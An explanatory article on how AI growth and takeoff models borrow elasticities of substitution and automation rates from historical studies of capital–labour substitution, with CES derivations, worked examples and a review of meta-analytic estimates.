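# Elasticities and automation rates from past automation in AI growth and takeoff models

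## Tasks, bottlenecks and the elasticity of substitution

Growth and takeoff models of artificial intelligence (AI) use equations to forecast how fast an economy will grow, or how fast AI itself will improve, as machines take over work that people now do. These forecasts depend on two kinds of number. An elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Automation figures give the share of work that machines already do and how quickly they take over the rest. There is no long record of advanced AI from which to measure either, so modellers often take both from studies of earlier machines such as tractors, industrial robots and computers.

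The elasticity matters because AI does some kinds of work very cheaply and other kinds badly or not at all, and it helps determine how much the remaining work holds back total output. Computers offer a partial precedent. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones attributes this to "weak links", also called bottlenecks, which are scarce tasks that limit total output however fast everything else improves.

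### The task-based model

Most of these models divide production into tasks, which are units of work that either people or machines can do. A restaurant, for example, has to take orders, cook, serve and wash up, and it produces meals only if all of these tasks are done. At any moment, people do some of the tasks and machines do the others. Automating a task means moving it from people to machines.

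These models usually keep the list of tasks fixed, even though many jobs are new. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, handle this by defining tasks broadly. "Till the soil" has always been a task in farming, but the procedure has changed from hand tools to an ox and plough to a tractor guided by satellite. They acknowledge that some tasks, such as repairing the computer, did not always exist, but they accept the simplification because it keeps the mathematics manageable.

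The approach entered growth theory with Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which models inventions that reduce the need for labour but raise the need for capital (machines, buildings and equipment). In its simplest form, the model implies that as machines take over more tasks, both the growth rate and capital's share of income should keep rising. But in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested in *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018) that one reason may be that new tasks for people appear as quickly as machines take over old ones.

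Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, found another, the one that matters most for AI models. They assumed that tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Automation has two opposing effects on capital's share of income. Machines do more of the tasks, which raises the share. But whatever machines make in abundance becomes cheap, and buyers spend a smaller part of their money on it, which lowers the share. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Output grows steadily and capital's share levels off at around one third, even though machines eventually do almost all tasks.

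### The formula and its one crucial number

To say how strongly tasks complement each other, economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another. If buyers respond by using 0.3% more of it relative to the other, σ is 0.3. A CES function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution) combines inputs into output and keeps σ the same whatever the quantities. For two tasks it reads:

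Y = [a·X₁^ρ + (1 − a)·X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, and X₁ and X₂ are the amounts done of the first and second tasks. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of the first task, and 1 − a is the weight on the second. The exponent ρ (rho), called the substitution parameter, expresses σ on a different scale, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ) and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Models with many tasks add a term of the same kind for each one.

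At σ = 0 the two inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio. Trammell and Korinek's (2023) survey of this literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, gives the examples of left and right shoes, and of bicycle frames and wheels. Extra left shoes are useless without right shoes to match.

When the elasticity of substitution is between zero and one, some substitution is possible but not much. Inputs in this range are called complements, and ρ is negative. Food and other goods are an example. When food was scarce, people spent a large share of their income on it because more furniture could not make up for eating less. As food became plentiful, that share shrank.

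When the elasticity is exactly one, the price change and the quantity change cancel out, as they do for someone who spends £10 a week on coffee whatever a cup costs. This is the case ρ = 0, where the formula above is undefined and a simpler one called Cobb–Douglas replaces it: Y = X₁^a · X₂^(1 − a). The inputs' shares of total spending then stay fixed at a and 1 − a.

When σ is above one, an input that gets cheaper takes a growing share of the budget. Trammell and Korinek give the example of factory goods and handmade goods. As factory goods became abundant, people spent a larger share of their incomes on them. In the extreme case of perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and ρ is 1. Petrol from two stations on the same street is a nearly perfect substitute, since drivers buy only from the cheaper station if the prices differ.

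The table converts between the two scales for values common in AI models. Its last column applies the formula to two equally important tasks, both starting at 1, when the amount done of one rises tenfold and the other stays the same.

| σ | ρ | Output after the tenfold rise (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.82 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.41 |
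| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | 3.16 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 5.50 |

So the same technical advance raises output by about a third if σ is 0.3 and by about 140% if σ is 0.7. When σ is below one, output also has a ceiling, however much of the abundant task gets done. The relationship between σ and ρ is nonlinear, so moving σ from 0.2 to 0.3 changes ρ by about 1.7, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 changes ρ by less than 0.6. Averaging two estimates of σ therefore gives a different answer from converting them to ρ first and then averaging.

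### Substitutes within a task, complements between tasks

In a task-based model, AI is both a substitute for people and a complement to them. Within a single task, Jones and Tonetti treat machines and people as perfect substitutes, so the amount done is the sum of what each does, and the firm uses whichever does more per unit of cost. For example, a dishwasher that rents for £20 an hour and cleans 400 plates in that time cleans 20 plates per pound. A worker paid £15 an hour who cleans 150 plates in that time cleans 10 per pound, so the firm uses the machine. If the rent were £80, the machine would clean only 5 plates per pound, and the firm would use the worker instead.

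The output of one task, however, is a poor substitute for the output of another. No quantity of clean plates replaces a cooked meal. An AI system can therefore fully replace a person at one task and still add little to total output, because the tasks around it have not sped up. Older models with just two inputs, capital and labour, have to treat them as either complements or substitutes, whereas the task model allows both relationships at once.

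Most historical studies estimate the capital–labour elasticity, which measures how easily firms swap machines for workers overall. But a task-based AI model requires a measure of how easily one task makes up for another, called the task elasticity. The two can differ because a firm can respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks, which makes swapping machines for workers look easier than swapping one task for another.

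### The share and the rate of automation

The second borrowed input shows up once the model has many tasks. Let β (beta) be the automated share, the fraction of tasks that machines do. Trammell and Korinek work through the simplest case, in which all tasks matter equally and machines are equally good at every task they can do. The total stock of machines K then spreads over the automated tasks, with K/β for each, and the labour force L spreads over the rest, with L/(1 − β) for each. Output is:

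Y = [β·(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)·(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and there are ten units of machines and one of labour. Doubling the machines raises output by only 5%, because the automated tasks were already well supplied. Keeping the original machines but automating another tenth of all tasks raises output by 40%. Most of that gain comes from the same workforce covering four tenths of the tasks instead of five, which gives each remaining task a quarter more labour. This is why Aghion and colleagues say that automation, when tasks are complements, works like an improvement in labour and spreads capital more thinly, a result that surprised them.

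The 40% gain depends on displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks. If they stopped working altogether, the gain in this example would be about 17%. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, lets users assume either that workers move freely or that they never move. Free movement is the default, and Epoch AI concedes that it could make the economic impact look too fast. Real labour markets presumably fall between these extremes.

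A forecast needs both the current automated share of tasks, β, and the rate at which it grows. Jones and Tonetti define the automation rate, x, as the fraction of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year, which is the yearly increase in β divided by 1 − β. If people do 40% of tasks and x is 2%, the automated share rises by 0.8 percentage points in the first year and slightly less in each later year. After ten years, people still do about 33% of tasks. If x stays constant, the share done by people never reaches zero, which matters a good deal in a model where the last tasks to be automated are the bottleneck.

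### Compute-centric models and calibration

One way to project the future pace of automation is from computing power, or "compute". In the approach Davidson (2023) describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, AI capabilities rise continuously as developers use more compute to train their systems and find better algorithms. Modellers combine the two into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result counts the same as twice as many chips. *GATE* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy has halved every 9 to 16 months.

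Compute-centric models link effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. In *GATE*, the share does not rise until the largest training run passes a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task. Full automation requires about 10^36.5 operations by default, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run when the model starts in early 2025. Davidson uses a similar link to measure takeoff speed, mainly as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

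Compute may indicate which tasks AI will be able to do, but not how much the remaining tasks will limit output. To model that limit, modellers use calibration, which means setting a parameter from data or earlier studies before running the model. Aghion and colleagues give the main argument for using old data. If AI is the latest phase of an automation process that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through the steam engine to computer chips, then that history can "discipline our modeling of AI". Jones and Tonetti rely more on this history than the compute-centric modellers do, because they calibrate the process of automation itself to the past, along with a task elasticity of 0.3.

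*GATE* shows how loose the procedure can be. Epoch AI took a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ from a survey by Knoblach and colleagues of long-run, economy-wide estimates, converted both ends to ρ and chose a default near the middle, −0.65 (a σ of about 0.61). The exact midpoint is −0.69, and averaging the two values of σ before converting would have given a ρ of about −0.52. The estimates measure substitution between capital and labour, but *GATE* applies the result to substitution between tasks. Users can set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2 (a σ of 0.17 to 0.83) but cannot make it positive, so the model assumes that tasks are complements.

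*GATE* starts with 10% of tasks automated, based on two pieces of evidence. Spending on compute rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which under *GATE*'s equations implies that machines could do about a tenth of the tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found a net change of roughly 10% in the task content of production, a measure of how work divides between people and machines, in data for 1987 to 2017. The agreement between the two figures gives less support than it seems to, because Acemoglu and Restrepo measured a change over thirty years, while *GATE*'s starting value is a level at one date. Epoch AI says that the parameter corresponds only loosely to a real share of tasks, and allows values from 5% to 20%.

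A more basic worry is that the elasticity may not be constant. A CES function has the same σ whether machines are scarce or overwhelmingly abundant. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this is literally true, since σ may depend on the ratio of labour to capital and may drift over time for other reasons. They still consider a constant σ a helpful starting point. But historical estimates come from economies with particular amounts of machinery per worker, and a model of AI growth may apply them to an economy with thousands of digital workers for every human.

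## How a low elasticity limits the gains from automation

When tasks are complements, there is a limit to how much output can rise if machines improve at only some of them. Jones and Tonetti calculate this limit by assuming that machines become infinitely good at one group of tasks while the rest of the economy stays the same. The limit depends only on σ and the share of all costs that goes to the automated group today (s). AI could not raise output by more than this just by doing those tasks better.

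### Deriving the ceiling

Call the output of the automated group X₁ and the output of all other tasks X₂. With both sides raised to the power ρ, the CES function reads:

Y^ρ = a·X₁^ρ + (1 − a)·X₂^ρ

Nobody can observe the weight a directly, so the first step is to replace it with a cost share, which economists can estimate from national accounts. In a competitive market, an input earns what one more unit of it adds to output. For the automated group, that is a·(X₁/Y)^(ρ − 1). Multiplying by the quantity X₁ and dividing by total output Y gives the group's share of all costs, and the same calculation for the other tasks gives the remainder:

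s = a·(X₁/Y)^ρ  and  1 − s = (1 − a)·(X₂/Y)^ρ

Now let X₁ grow without limit. Since tasks are complements, ρ is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is almost zero (1,000 to the power −2 is one millionth). The first term of the CES function therefore disappears. If Y′ is the new level of output, what remains is Y′^ρ = (1 − a)·X₂^ρ. Dividing both sides by Y^ρ gives:

(Y′/Y)^ρ = (1 − a)·(X₂/Y)^ρ = 1 − s

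The last step is to raise both sides to the power 1/ρ, which equals −σ/(1 − σ):

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Aghion and colleagues had a related result, but it depends on the fraction of tasks that machines do, which is much harder to observe than a cost share.

When the cost share s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1 − σ). The gain is about equal to s at σ = 0.5, a bit less than half of s at σ = 0.3, and about three times s at σ = 0.75. As σ approaches one, the exponent grows without limit, and so does output.

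### Software and cognitive work

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If everything that software does today became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by only 0.9% at σ = 0.3 (the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer), about 2% at σ = 0.5, and 6% at σ = 0.75.

The 2% in this example covers only the work that software already does. If cheap programming also lets machines take over bookkeeping or scheduling from people, s should include the cost of that work too.

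Their more ambitious example covers all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3 the exponent is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and 1.5^0.43 is 1.19. Output therefore rises by 19% (they report 18%), about as much as the US economy grows in nine years at its ordinary rate of 2%.

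Doubling the output of the cognitive tasks raises total output by 14%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 18.9%, which is nearly all of that gain. So at σ = 0.3 it hardly matters whether AI does ten times as much cognitive work as people do now or a million times as much. It matters a great deal at σ = 0.7, where a tenfold increase raises total output by 73%, less than half of the 158% gain from infinite productivity.

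### Why σ matters more as automation spreads

The table shows how many times larger output becomes when tasks with a given cost share become infinitely productive and nothing else changes.

| Cost share of the automated tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 2.58 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 5.04 |
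| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 215 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 46,000 |

If only software is automated, predictions using σ = 0.7 and σ = 0.3 differ by about 4% of GDP. If cognitive work is automated, the predicted economy is about twice as large with σ = 0.7 as with σ = 0.3. When the automated tasks make up 90% of costs, the two predictions differ by a factor of 80. An error in σ that has little effect on a forecast for today's AI can therefore make a forecast for much more capable AI badly wrong.

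At low values of σ, most of the gain from automation also comes late. With σ at 0.3, automating the first half of the economy raises output by only 35%, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by 2.7. This fits Jones's view that growth will speed up a lot only once machines have removed the vast majority of weak links.

### When workers and capital respond

If nothing else changes, the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. The gain is larger if they move to other work.

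To see how much larger, split the economy into three groups of tasks that each account for a third of costs: cognitive work, other human work, and work that machines already do. Set output and the amount done in each group to 1 at the start. With σ at 0.3, ρ is −2.33, and the function becomes:

Y^ρ = ⅓·(cognitive work)^ρ + ⅓·(other human work)^ρ + ⅓·(machine work)^ρ

When cognitive work becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero. If nothing else changes, the other two terms total 0.667, and raising their sum to the power 1/ρ (−0.43) gives 1.19, as before.

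Output rises more if the cognitive workers move into the other human work. If everyone earns the same wage, the two groups of workers are equally large, so the move doubles the labour in those tasks. Since 2^(−2.33) is 0.198, the sum becomes ⅓ × 0.198 + ⅓ = 0.399. Raising this to the power −0.43 gives 1.48, so output rises by 48% instead of 19%. This assumes that all the cognitive workers find new jobs and do them as well as the people already there.

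Adding still more labour would help much less, and even an unlimited supply would raise output by only 60%, because the existing machines would be the bottleneck. But people can build more machines. If investment keeps the capital stock growing in proportion to output, as standard growth models assume for the long run, the machine term becomes ⅓·Y^ρ, and solving for Y gives 2 × 2^0.43, or 2.69, a gain of 169%. A formula in Jones and Tonetti for workers who are equally good at every task also gives 2.69. Halving the share of tasks that people do multiplies each worker's effective contribution to output by 2^(1/(1 − σ)).

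With the same technology and elasticity, the gain is 19%, 48% or 169%, depending on whether workers and capital adjust. The 19% is best read as the gain from AI before the rest of the economy has had time to respond.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this adjustment with σ at 0.5. In its most extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the work that people did before and is slightly more than twice as productive at it by 2030. Labour starts with 60% of income, so these tasks account for 18% of costs. Infinite productivity in these tasks would raise GDP by 22% if nothing else changed. In the full model, GDP rises by 32% because some displaced workers find other jobs and the capital stock expands by more than half. GDP rises this much even though the productivity gain is far from infinite and unemployment reaches almost 12%.

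Their result depends heavily on how readily capital expands. If the capital stock grows by only 1% for each 1% rise in its rental price, GDP rises by 21%, and the average wage falls 9% below what it would have been without AI. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP rises by 43% and the average wage by 30%.

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett makes a similar calculation for work that people can do from home, which he puts at 34% of tasks. His cautious scenario assumes a σ of 0.5, between 100 and 1,000 times as many remote workers (nearly all of them digital), and half of the displaced people moving to other tasks. US output roughly doubles in this scenario, compared with an increase to about 1.5 times its original level if the formula is applied with nothing else changing. A reply, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, gives a range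 of 1.5 to 3 times, depending on how many workers move to other tasks.

Barnett thinks 0.5 is too pessimistic and prefers a σ of about 10, which removes the ceiling and makes output grow more than tenfold. But a high elasticity today does not guarantee a high one later. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* gives the example of an economy of accountants and bricklayers. Both trades need some remote and some in-person work in nearly fixed proportions, but customers switch easily between the two. When remote work gets cheaper, customers buy more accounting, which uses a lot of it, and the economy as a whole looks very flexible. Once most of the available labour is in accounting, the in-person work that accountants still need limits further growth. In one version, the overall elasticity starts at about 10, but output levels off at 2.3 times its starting level.

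Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, lists further ways the rest of the economy could change. Companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottleneck tasks, where improvements would be most valuable. AI systems might come to work like extra employees, whose numbers grow much faster than the human labour force. And better tools could make people more productive at the tasks they keep, a possibility Jones and Tonetti rule out by treating people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task. All three would raise the gain, but Coey does not estimate by how much, and admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them into a model.

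### The level of output and its growth rate

A ceiling on the total rise in output does not determine how fast the rise happens. The 48% gain adds about 2 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread over twenty years, and about 8 points if it is spread over five, after which growth drops back to its old rate. A low σ is therefore compatible with a few years of very fast growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is growing by 15% a year in 2030 even though σ is only 0.5.

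The ceiling also rises as machines learn to do more tasks. In the simplest version of the model in Jones and Tonetti, where people are equally good at everything, concentrating the workforce on fewer tasks adds x/(1 − σ) to the yearly growth of labour's effective productivity, where x is the automation rate. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is 0.3, this adds 2.9% a year, even if no one gets better at their job. This growth can continue as long as some tasks remain to be automated.

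The gains from automation are limited if machines can never do some of the necessary tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy where machines can never do 5% of tasks, and suggest a few that people will probably keep for several decades at least, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. At σ = 0.3, making the other 95% infinitely productive multiplies output by 3.6 if nothing else changes. In the long run, output per person can then grow only as fast as people get better at the last 5%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which work that improves slowly takes up a growing share of total spending and eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows.

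### When no necessary task needs people

All of these limits come from combining abundant machine work with scarce human work. If machines can do every necessary task, the scarcity of human work doesn't limit output, and the elasticity between the two no longer affects long-run growth.

Suppose a restaurant needs one unit of cooking and one of serving for every meal, and neither can substitute for the other (σ = 0). If machines can do both tasks, and cooking a meal takes 2 units of computing power and serving it takes 3, the restaurant can produce 20 meals with 100 units and 40 with 200. Output doubles with computing power even though the tasks are perfect complements, because the restaurant can expand both together. If serving required people, and the staff could serve only 10 meals, the restaurant could not produce more than 10, however much computing power it had.

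Human work still has value in the automated restaurant. If people serve ten meals, they save 30 units of computing power, which is enough for six more meals, so 100 units now produce 26. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a general version of this result. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines end up doing all "bottleneck" work, meaning work without which output cannot keep growing. Output becomes the sum of what computers and people contribute, whatever the original production function was. It grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. People may keep some other work entirely, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, but this does not slow growth.

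The speed at which such an economy can add machines limits its growth. Jones and Tonetti write output in this case as Y = B·K, where K is the stock of capital and B is its productivity. Suppose B is 0.4, a fifth of output goes into new machines, and 5% of existing machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If better technology doubles B, the stock grows by 11% a year. Because B keeps rising in their model, growth keeps accelerating and eventually explodes. Restrepo finds no such explosion, mainly because he takes the growth of computing power as given instead of letting a richer economy build computers faster.

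Whether an economy ever gets this far depends on the last few tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at each task as data accumulate. If tasks are complements and this improvement has no limit, machines eventually do every task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) identifies two ways people could remain necessary. Computing power could level off before there is enough to automate the tasks that need the most of it, or some essential physical task could be impossible to automate with any amount of computing power.

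Energy and materials could also run short. Restrepo sometimes treats computing power as a bundle that includes energy, and he expects plenty of room for growth. He cites estimates that the world's computers now perform about 10^21 operations per second and could reach 10^54 in the long run. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) is less optimistic, because AI will not create more land or natural resources.

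If some natural resource were essential and impossible to expand, the ceiling would return, set by that resource instead of human labour. If such resources made up 10% of today's costs and everything else became unlimited, the 90% row of the table would apply, and output could reach 2.7 times today's level at σ = 0.3, or 215 times at σ = 0.7. But σ would then measure how easily other inputs can replace natural resources, which studies of machines replacing workers do not measure.

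## How historical data yield an elasticity between capital and labour

Economists cannot observe σ directly, so they infer it from data such as wages, the number of workers, the machines and buildings that firms own, and how income divides between labour and capital. The price of capital is harder to measure because most firms own their machines instead of renting them. Economists estimate it as what a year's use of a machine costs its owner, mainly from interest, wear and taxes.

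Firms that want to keep costs down use more capital per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of capital, and σ measures how much more. If a 10% rise in relative wages leads firms to use 5% more capital per worker, σ is about 0.5. If they use 15% more, σ is about 1.5.

Factor shares contain the same information. Suppose labour accounts for 60% of firms' spending on capital and labour before the wage rise. If capital per worker rises by 5%, labour's share goes up to 61.1%, because each worker costs 10% more and firms have replaced few of them. If capital per worker rises by 15%, labour's share falls to 58.9%. At σ = 1, the share stays at 60%.

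A regression makes this comparison for many plants, industries or years at once, by fitting an equation such as:

log(K/L) = constant + σ·log(w/r) + (σ − 1)·log(A_K/A_L)

K/L is capital per worker, w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of a unit of capital. A_K and A_L are the productivity of capital and of labour. If the productivity term stays constant, σ is the slope of the line relating capital per worker to relative wages. But productivity changes all the time, and nobody can measure A_K and A_L separately.

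### Separating substitution from technical change

The 15% rise in capital per worker in the example is also consistent with a σ of 0.5, if workers became 20% more productive relative to machines. At that σ, capital and labour are complements, so more productive workers need more machines. This raises capital per worker by about 10%, and the higher wage adds the other 5%. Prices and quantities are the same as they would be with a σ of 1.5 and no change in productivity. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that, without further assumptions, the two cases cannot be distinguished using any record of outputs, inputs and their marginal products.

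Recent US data show how much the estimate depends on those assumptions. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, calculates that between 1987 and 2021 the private sector's capital–labour ratio grew by 1.7% a year, while wages grew by 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a σ of about 1.9. But in Young's two best-fitting models, σ is 0.43 and 0.47. At those values, the rise in relative wages explains only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.7% annual growth, and technical change explains the rest.

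Such a low σ oddly implies that capital became less productive. In the best-fitting model, its productivity fell by 1% a year while that of labour rose by 1.7%. σ would have to be above 1.38 for neither to fall. Errors in measuring output are unlikely to explain the fall, since at σ = 0.5 total factor productivity would have had to grow by 1.2% a year between 2004 and 2021, compared with 0.3% in the official accounts.

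The result is less strange in the task model, where automation spreads capital over more tasks and acts like an improvement in labour. On this reading, the transfer of tasks from people to machines belongs in the productivity term, not in σ.

Young estimates σ from yearly data on 61 industries, making almost no use of changes in wages. Young assumes that unexpected gains in the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are unrelated. Each possible σ then implies a pattern in how the three inputs and total factor productivity move together, and Young chooses the value whose pattern best fits the data. With the same production structure but σ restricted to values above one, the estimates are between 1.5 and 1.6 and fit the data less well.

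The evidence for a low σ is weaker than the two precise estimates suggest. When Young holds each input's share of costs at its average, values of σ above and below one fit equally well, so the case against a high σ depends on how those shares vary. Young admits that accepting the exact estimates requires "restrictive articles of faith".

### Comparing plants in different places

Another way to avoid the problem is to find wage differences that technology did not cause. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) uses wage differences between local labour markets in the United States. Its main source is the Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years, and its plant-level estimates run from 1987 to 2007.

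*The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval 2018) introduced the method, which compares plants in the same industry and year. It assumes that machines cost the same everywhere, so only wages differ. Where wages were 10% higher, plants spent roughly 5% to 7% less on capital for each dollar spent on labour. This implies a plant-level σ between 0.3 and 0.5.

High local wages could still result from local technology, or from skills that the data miss. Oberfield and Raval therefore repeat the exercise using only the part of wage differences that they can trace to outside causes, such as climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant, or national booms in other industries, which force local factories to compete for workers. The estimates stay between about 0.3 and 0.6. Comparing only plants that belong to the same firm gives somewhat higher values,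 from 0.55 to 0.66, but firms that set similar wages at all their plants would push this estimate towards one.

An industry can substitute capital for labour even if none of its plants do. Suppose a town has one bakery that works by hand and another that uses machines. When wages rise, the price of handmade bread rises more, and some customers switch to the machine-made bread. Neither bakery has changed its methods, but the town now bakes with more capital per worker. In an extreme case that Hendrik Houthakker described in 1955, every plant has a σ of zero and the economy has a σ of one.

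In their simplest model, Oberfield and Raval combine the two kinds of substitution as a weighted average:

σ of the industry = (1 − χ)·(σ of the plant) + χ·ε

The weight χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. It is zero if all plants use the same mix of capital and labour, and one if some use only capital and the others only labour. ε (epsilon) measures how strongly business moves between plants when their costs change. In 1987 the averages were about 0.43 for the plant σ, 0.1 for χ and 2.9 for ε (adjusted for purchased materials). The formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68, which matches the reported average for industries. Shifts between industries raise the figure for manufacturing as a whole to 0.72.

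By 2007 σ had fallen to 0.54, so the 2021 paper gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7. About half of the decline occurred because customers had become less willing to switch between plants. Oberfield and Raval's 2014 version of *Micro Data and Macro Technology* put σ at about 0.7 and found it stable since 1970, so a model that borrows 0.7 from their work uses the top of the later range. Even that range may be too high. Once they allow for plants opening and closing, they can only say that σ lies between 0.35 and 0.65 on average.

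### How long firms have to adjust

A factory that has just bought machines will not replace them as soon as wages change. Following the same plants over time, Oberfield and Raval find an immediate σ of 0.21 and a long-run σ of 0.34, both for changes within existing plants only. Comparing places also captures long-run behaviour, because local wage differences last. Nearly all places with high wages in 1990 still had high wages in 2000.

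The gap between short-run and long-run estimates is wider in the literature as a whole. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found that explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones, other things equal.

Over still longer periods, inventors also respond to prices, by developing new ways to save on whatever has become expensive. In Oberfield and Raval's model, when σ starts below one, this response moves it closer to one but never above it. Five-year and fifty-year forecasts for the same economy therefore need different values of σ.

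### Publication bias and the average estimate

The average σ in Gechert and colleagues' collection is 0.9 when every study is weighted equally and 0.8 when every estimate is. Both averages include only the results that researchers chose to publish. Taken at face value, either would make Cobb–Douglas, which has a σ of one, look like a reasonable approximation.

Suppose the true σ is 0.5, and three researchers with poor data get −0.3, 0.5 and 1.3, which average to the true value. A negative σ would mean that firms use less capital per worker when labour becomes more expensive, so the researcher who gets −0.3 suspects a mistake and tries a different method. The researcher who gets 1.3 is just as far from the truth but has no similar reason to suspect a mistake. If only 0.5 and 1.3 are published, the published average is 0.9, almost twice the true value, even though each researcher has behaved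 sensibly.

Precise studies rarely produce estimates far from the truth, so this kind of selection affects them less. Gechert and colleagues use this to correct the average by fitting a line that relates each estimate to its standard error, which measures its imprecision. The line predicts a σ of 0.93 at a standard error of 0.5, and 0.49 at a standard error of zero. They take the second figure, rounded to 0.5, as the corrected average.

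A link between imprecision and high estimates could have other causes, such as methods that produce both. When Gechert and colleagues use each study's sample size to address this, the corrected average drops to 0.28. Four techniques that do not assume the link is linear give values from 0.43 to 0.55. One of these implies that positive estimates are six times as likely to be published as negative ones.

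Gechert and colleagues also give a lower figure, 0.3, which adjusts for more than publication bias. It is the σ they would expect from a study that follows what they consider best practice. They can get this figure by applying just two preferences. They prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, because countries differ in too many other ways. They also prefer studies that use information on how firms choose their capital, because studies based only on the demand for labour get values about 0.3 higher. A longer list of preferences also gives 0.3, but with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60. Going back to comparisons between countries raises the estimate to 0.5.

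Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, all for the United States. Their long-run range for the whole economy is 0.45 to 0.87, which *GATE* adopted. This range is also predicted from a regression across studies; Young reports the raw average as 0.54. In their 2016 working paper, *The Elasticity of Factor Substitution Between Capital and Labor*, they used 738 estimates and found a much narrower range of 0.6 to 0.7.

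Knoblach and colleagues attribute the wide variation in estimates mainly to how each study models technical change, while Gechert and colleagues find that these assumptions make little difference. Both teams agree that σ is below one and that estimates for single industries are close to those for the whole economy. The second point fits Oberfield and Raval's results, where the large gap is between plants and industries.

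| Study | What the figure is | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | Average, every study counts equally | 0.9 |
| Gechert and colleagues | Average, every estimate counts equally | 0.8 |
| Gechert and colleagues | Average corrected for publication bias | 0.5 |
| Gechert and colleagues | Prediction for a best-practice study | 0.3 |
| Knoblach and colleagues | Predicted long-run range, US economy | 0.45–0.87 |
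| Raval | Single US manufacturing plants | 0.3–0.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval | US manufacturing as a whole | 0.5–0.7 |
| Young | US industries, two best-fitting models | 0.43 and 0.47 |

These studies are much better at ruling out a σ of one than at distinguishing 0.3 from 0.7. Many of the pooled estimates also come from the same few datasets, so they provide less evidence than thousands of independent estimates would.

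### Estimates above one

About a fifth of the estimates that Gechert and colleagues collected are above one. The best known come from the debate over why labour's share of income has fallen. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ at 1.25, using differences in the price of capital across countries and over time, and Thomas Piketty put it at 1.3 to 1.6. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute the fall to cheaper investment goods, and Piketty attributes it to the accumulation of capital. Both explanations require a σ above one, because below one, cheaper or more plentiful capital raises labour's share, as in the example where it went from 60% to 61.1%.

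Andrew Glover and Jacob Short replied in 2020 that biases in Karabarbounis and Neiman's method had produced the high estimate. Gechert and colleagues agree, and their own results give one reason to doubt the estimate, since comparisons between countries yield elasticities about 0.2 higher than comparisons between industries. Adjusting for that difference would only lower the estimate from 1.25 to about 1.05, so rejecting it requires other reasons too.

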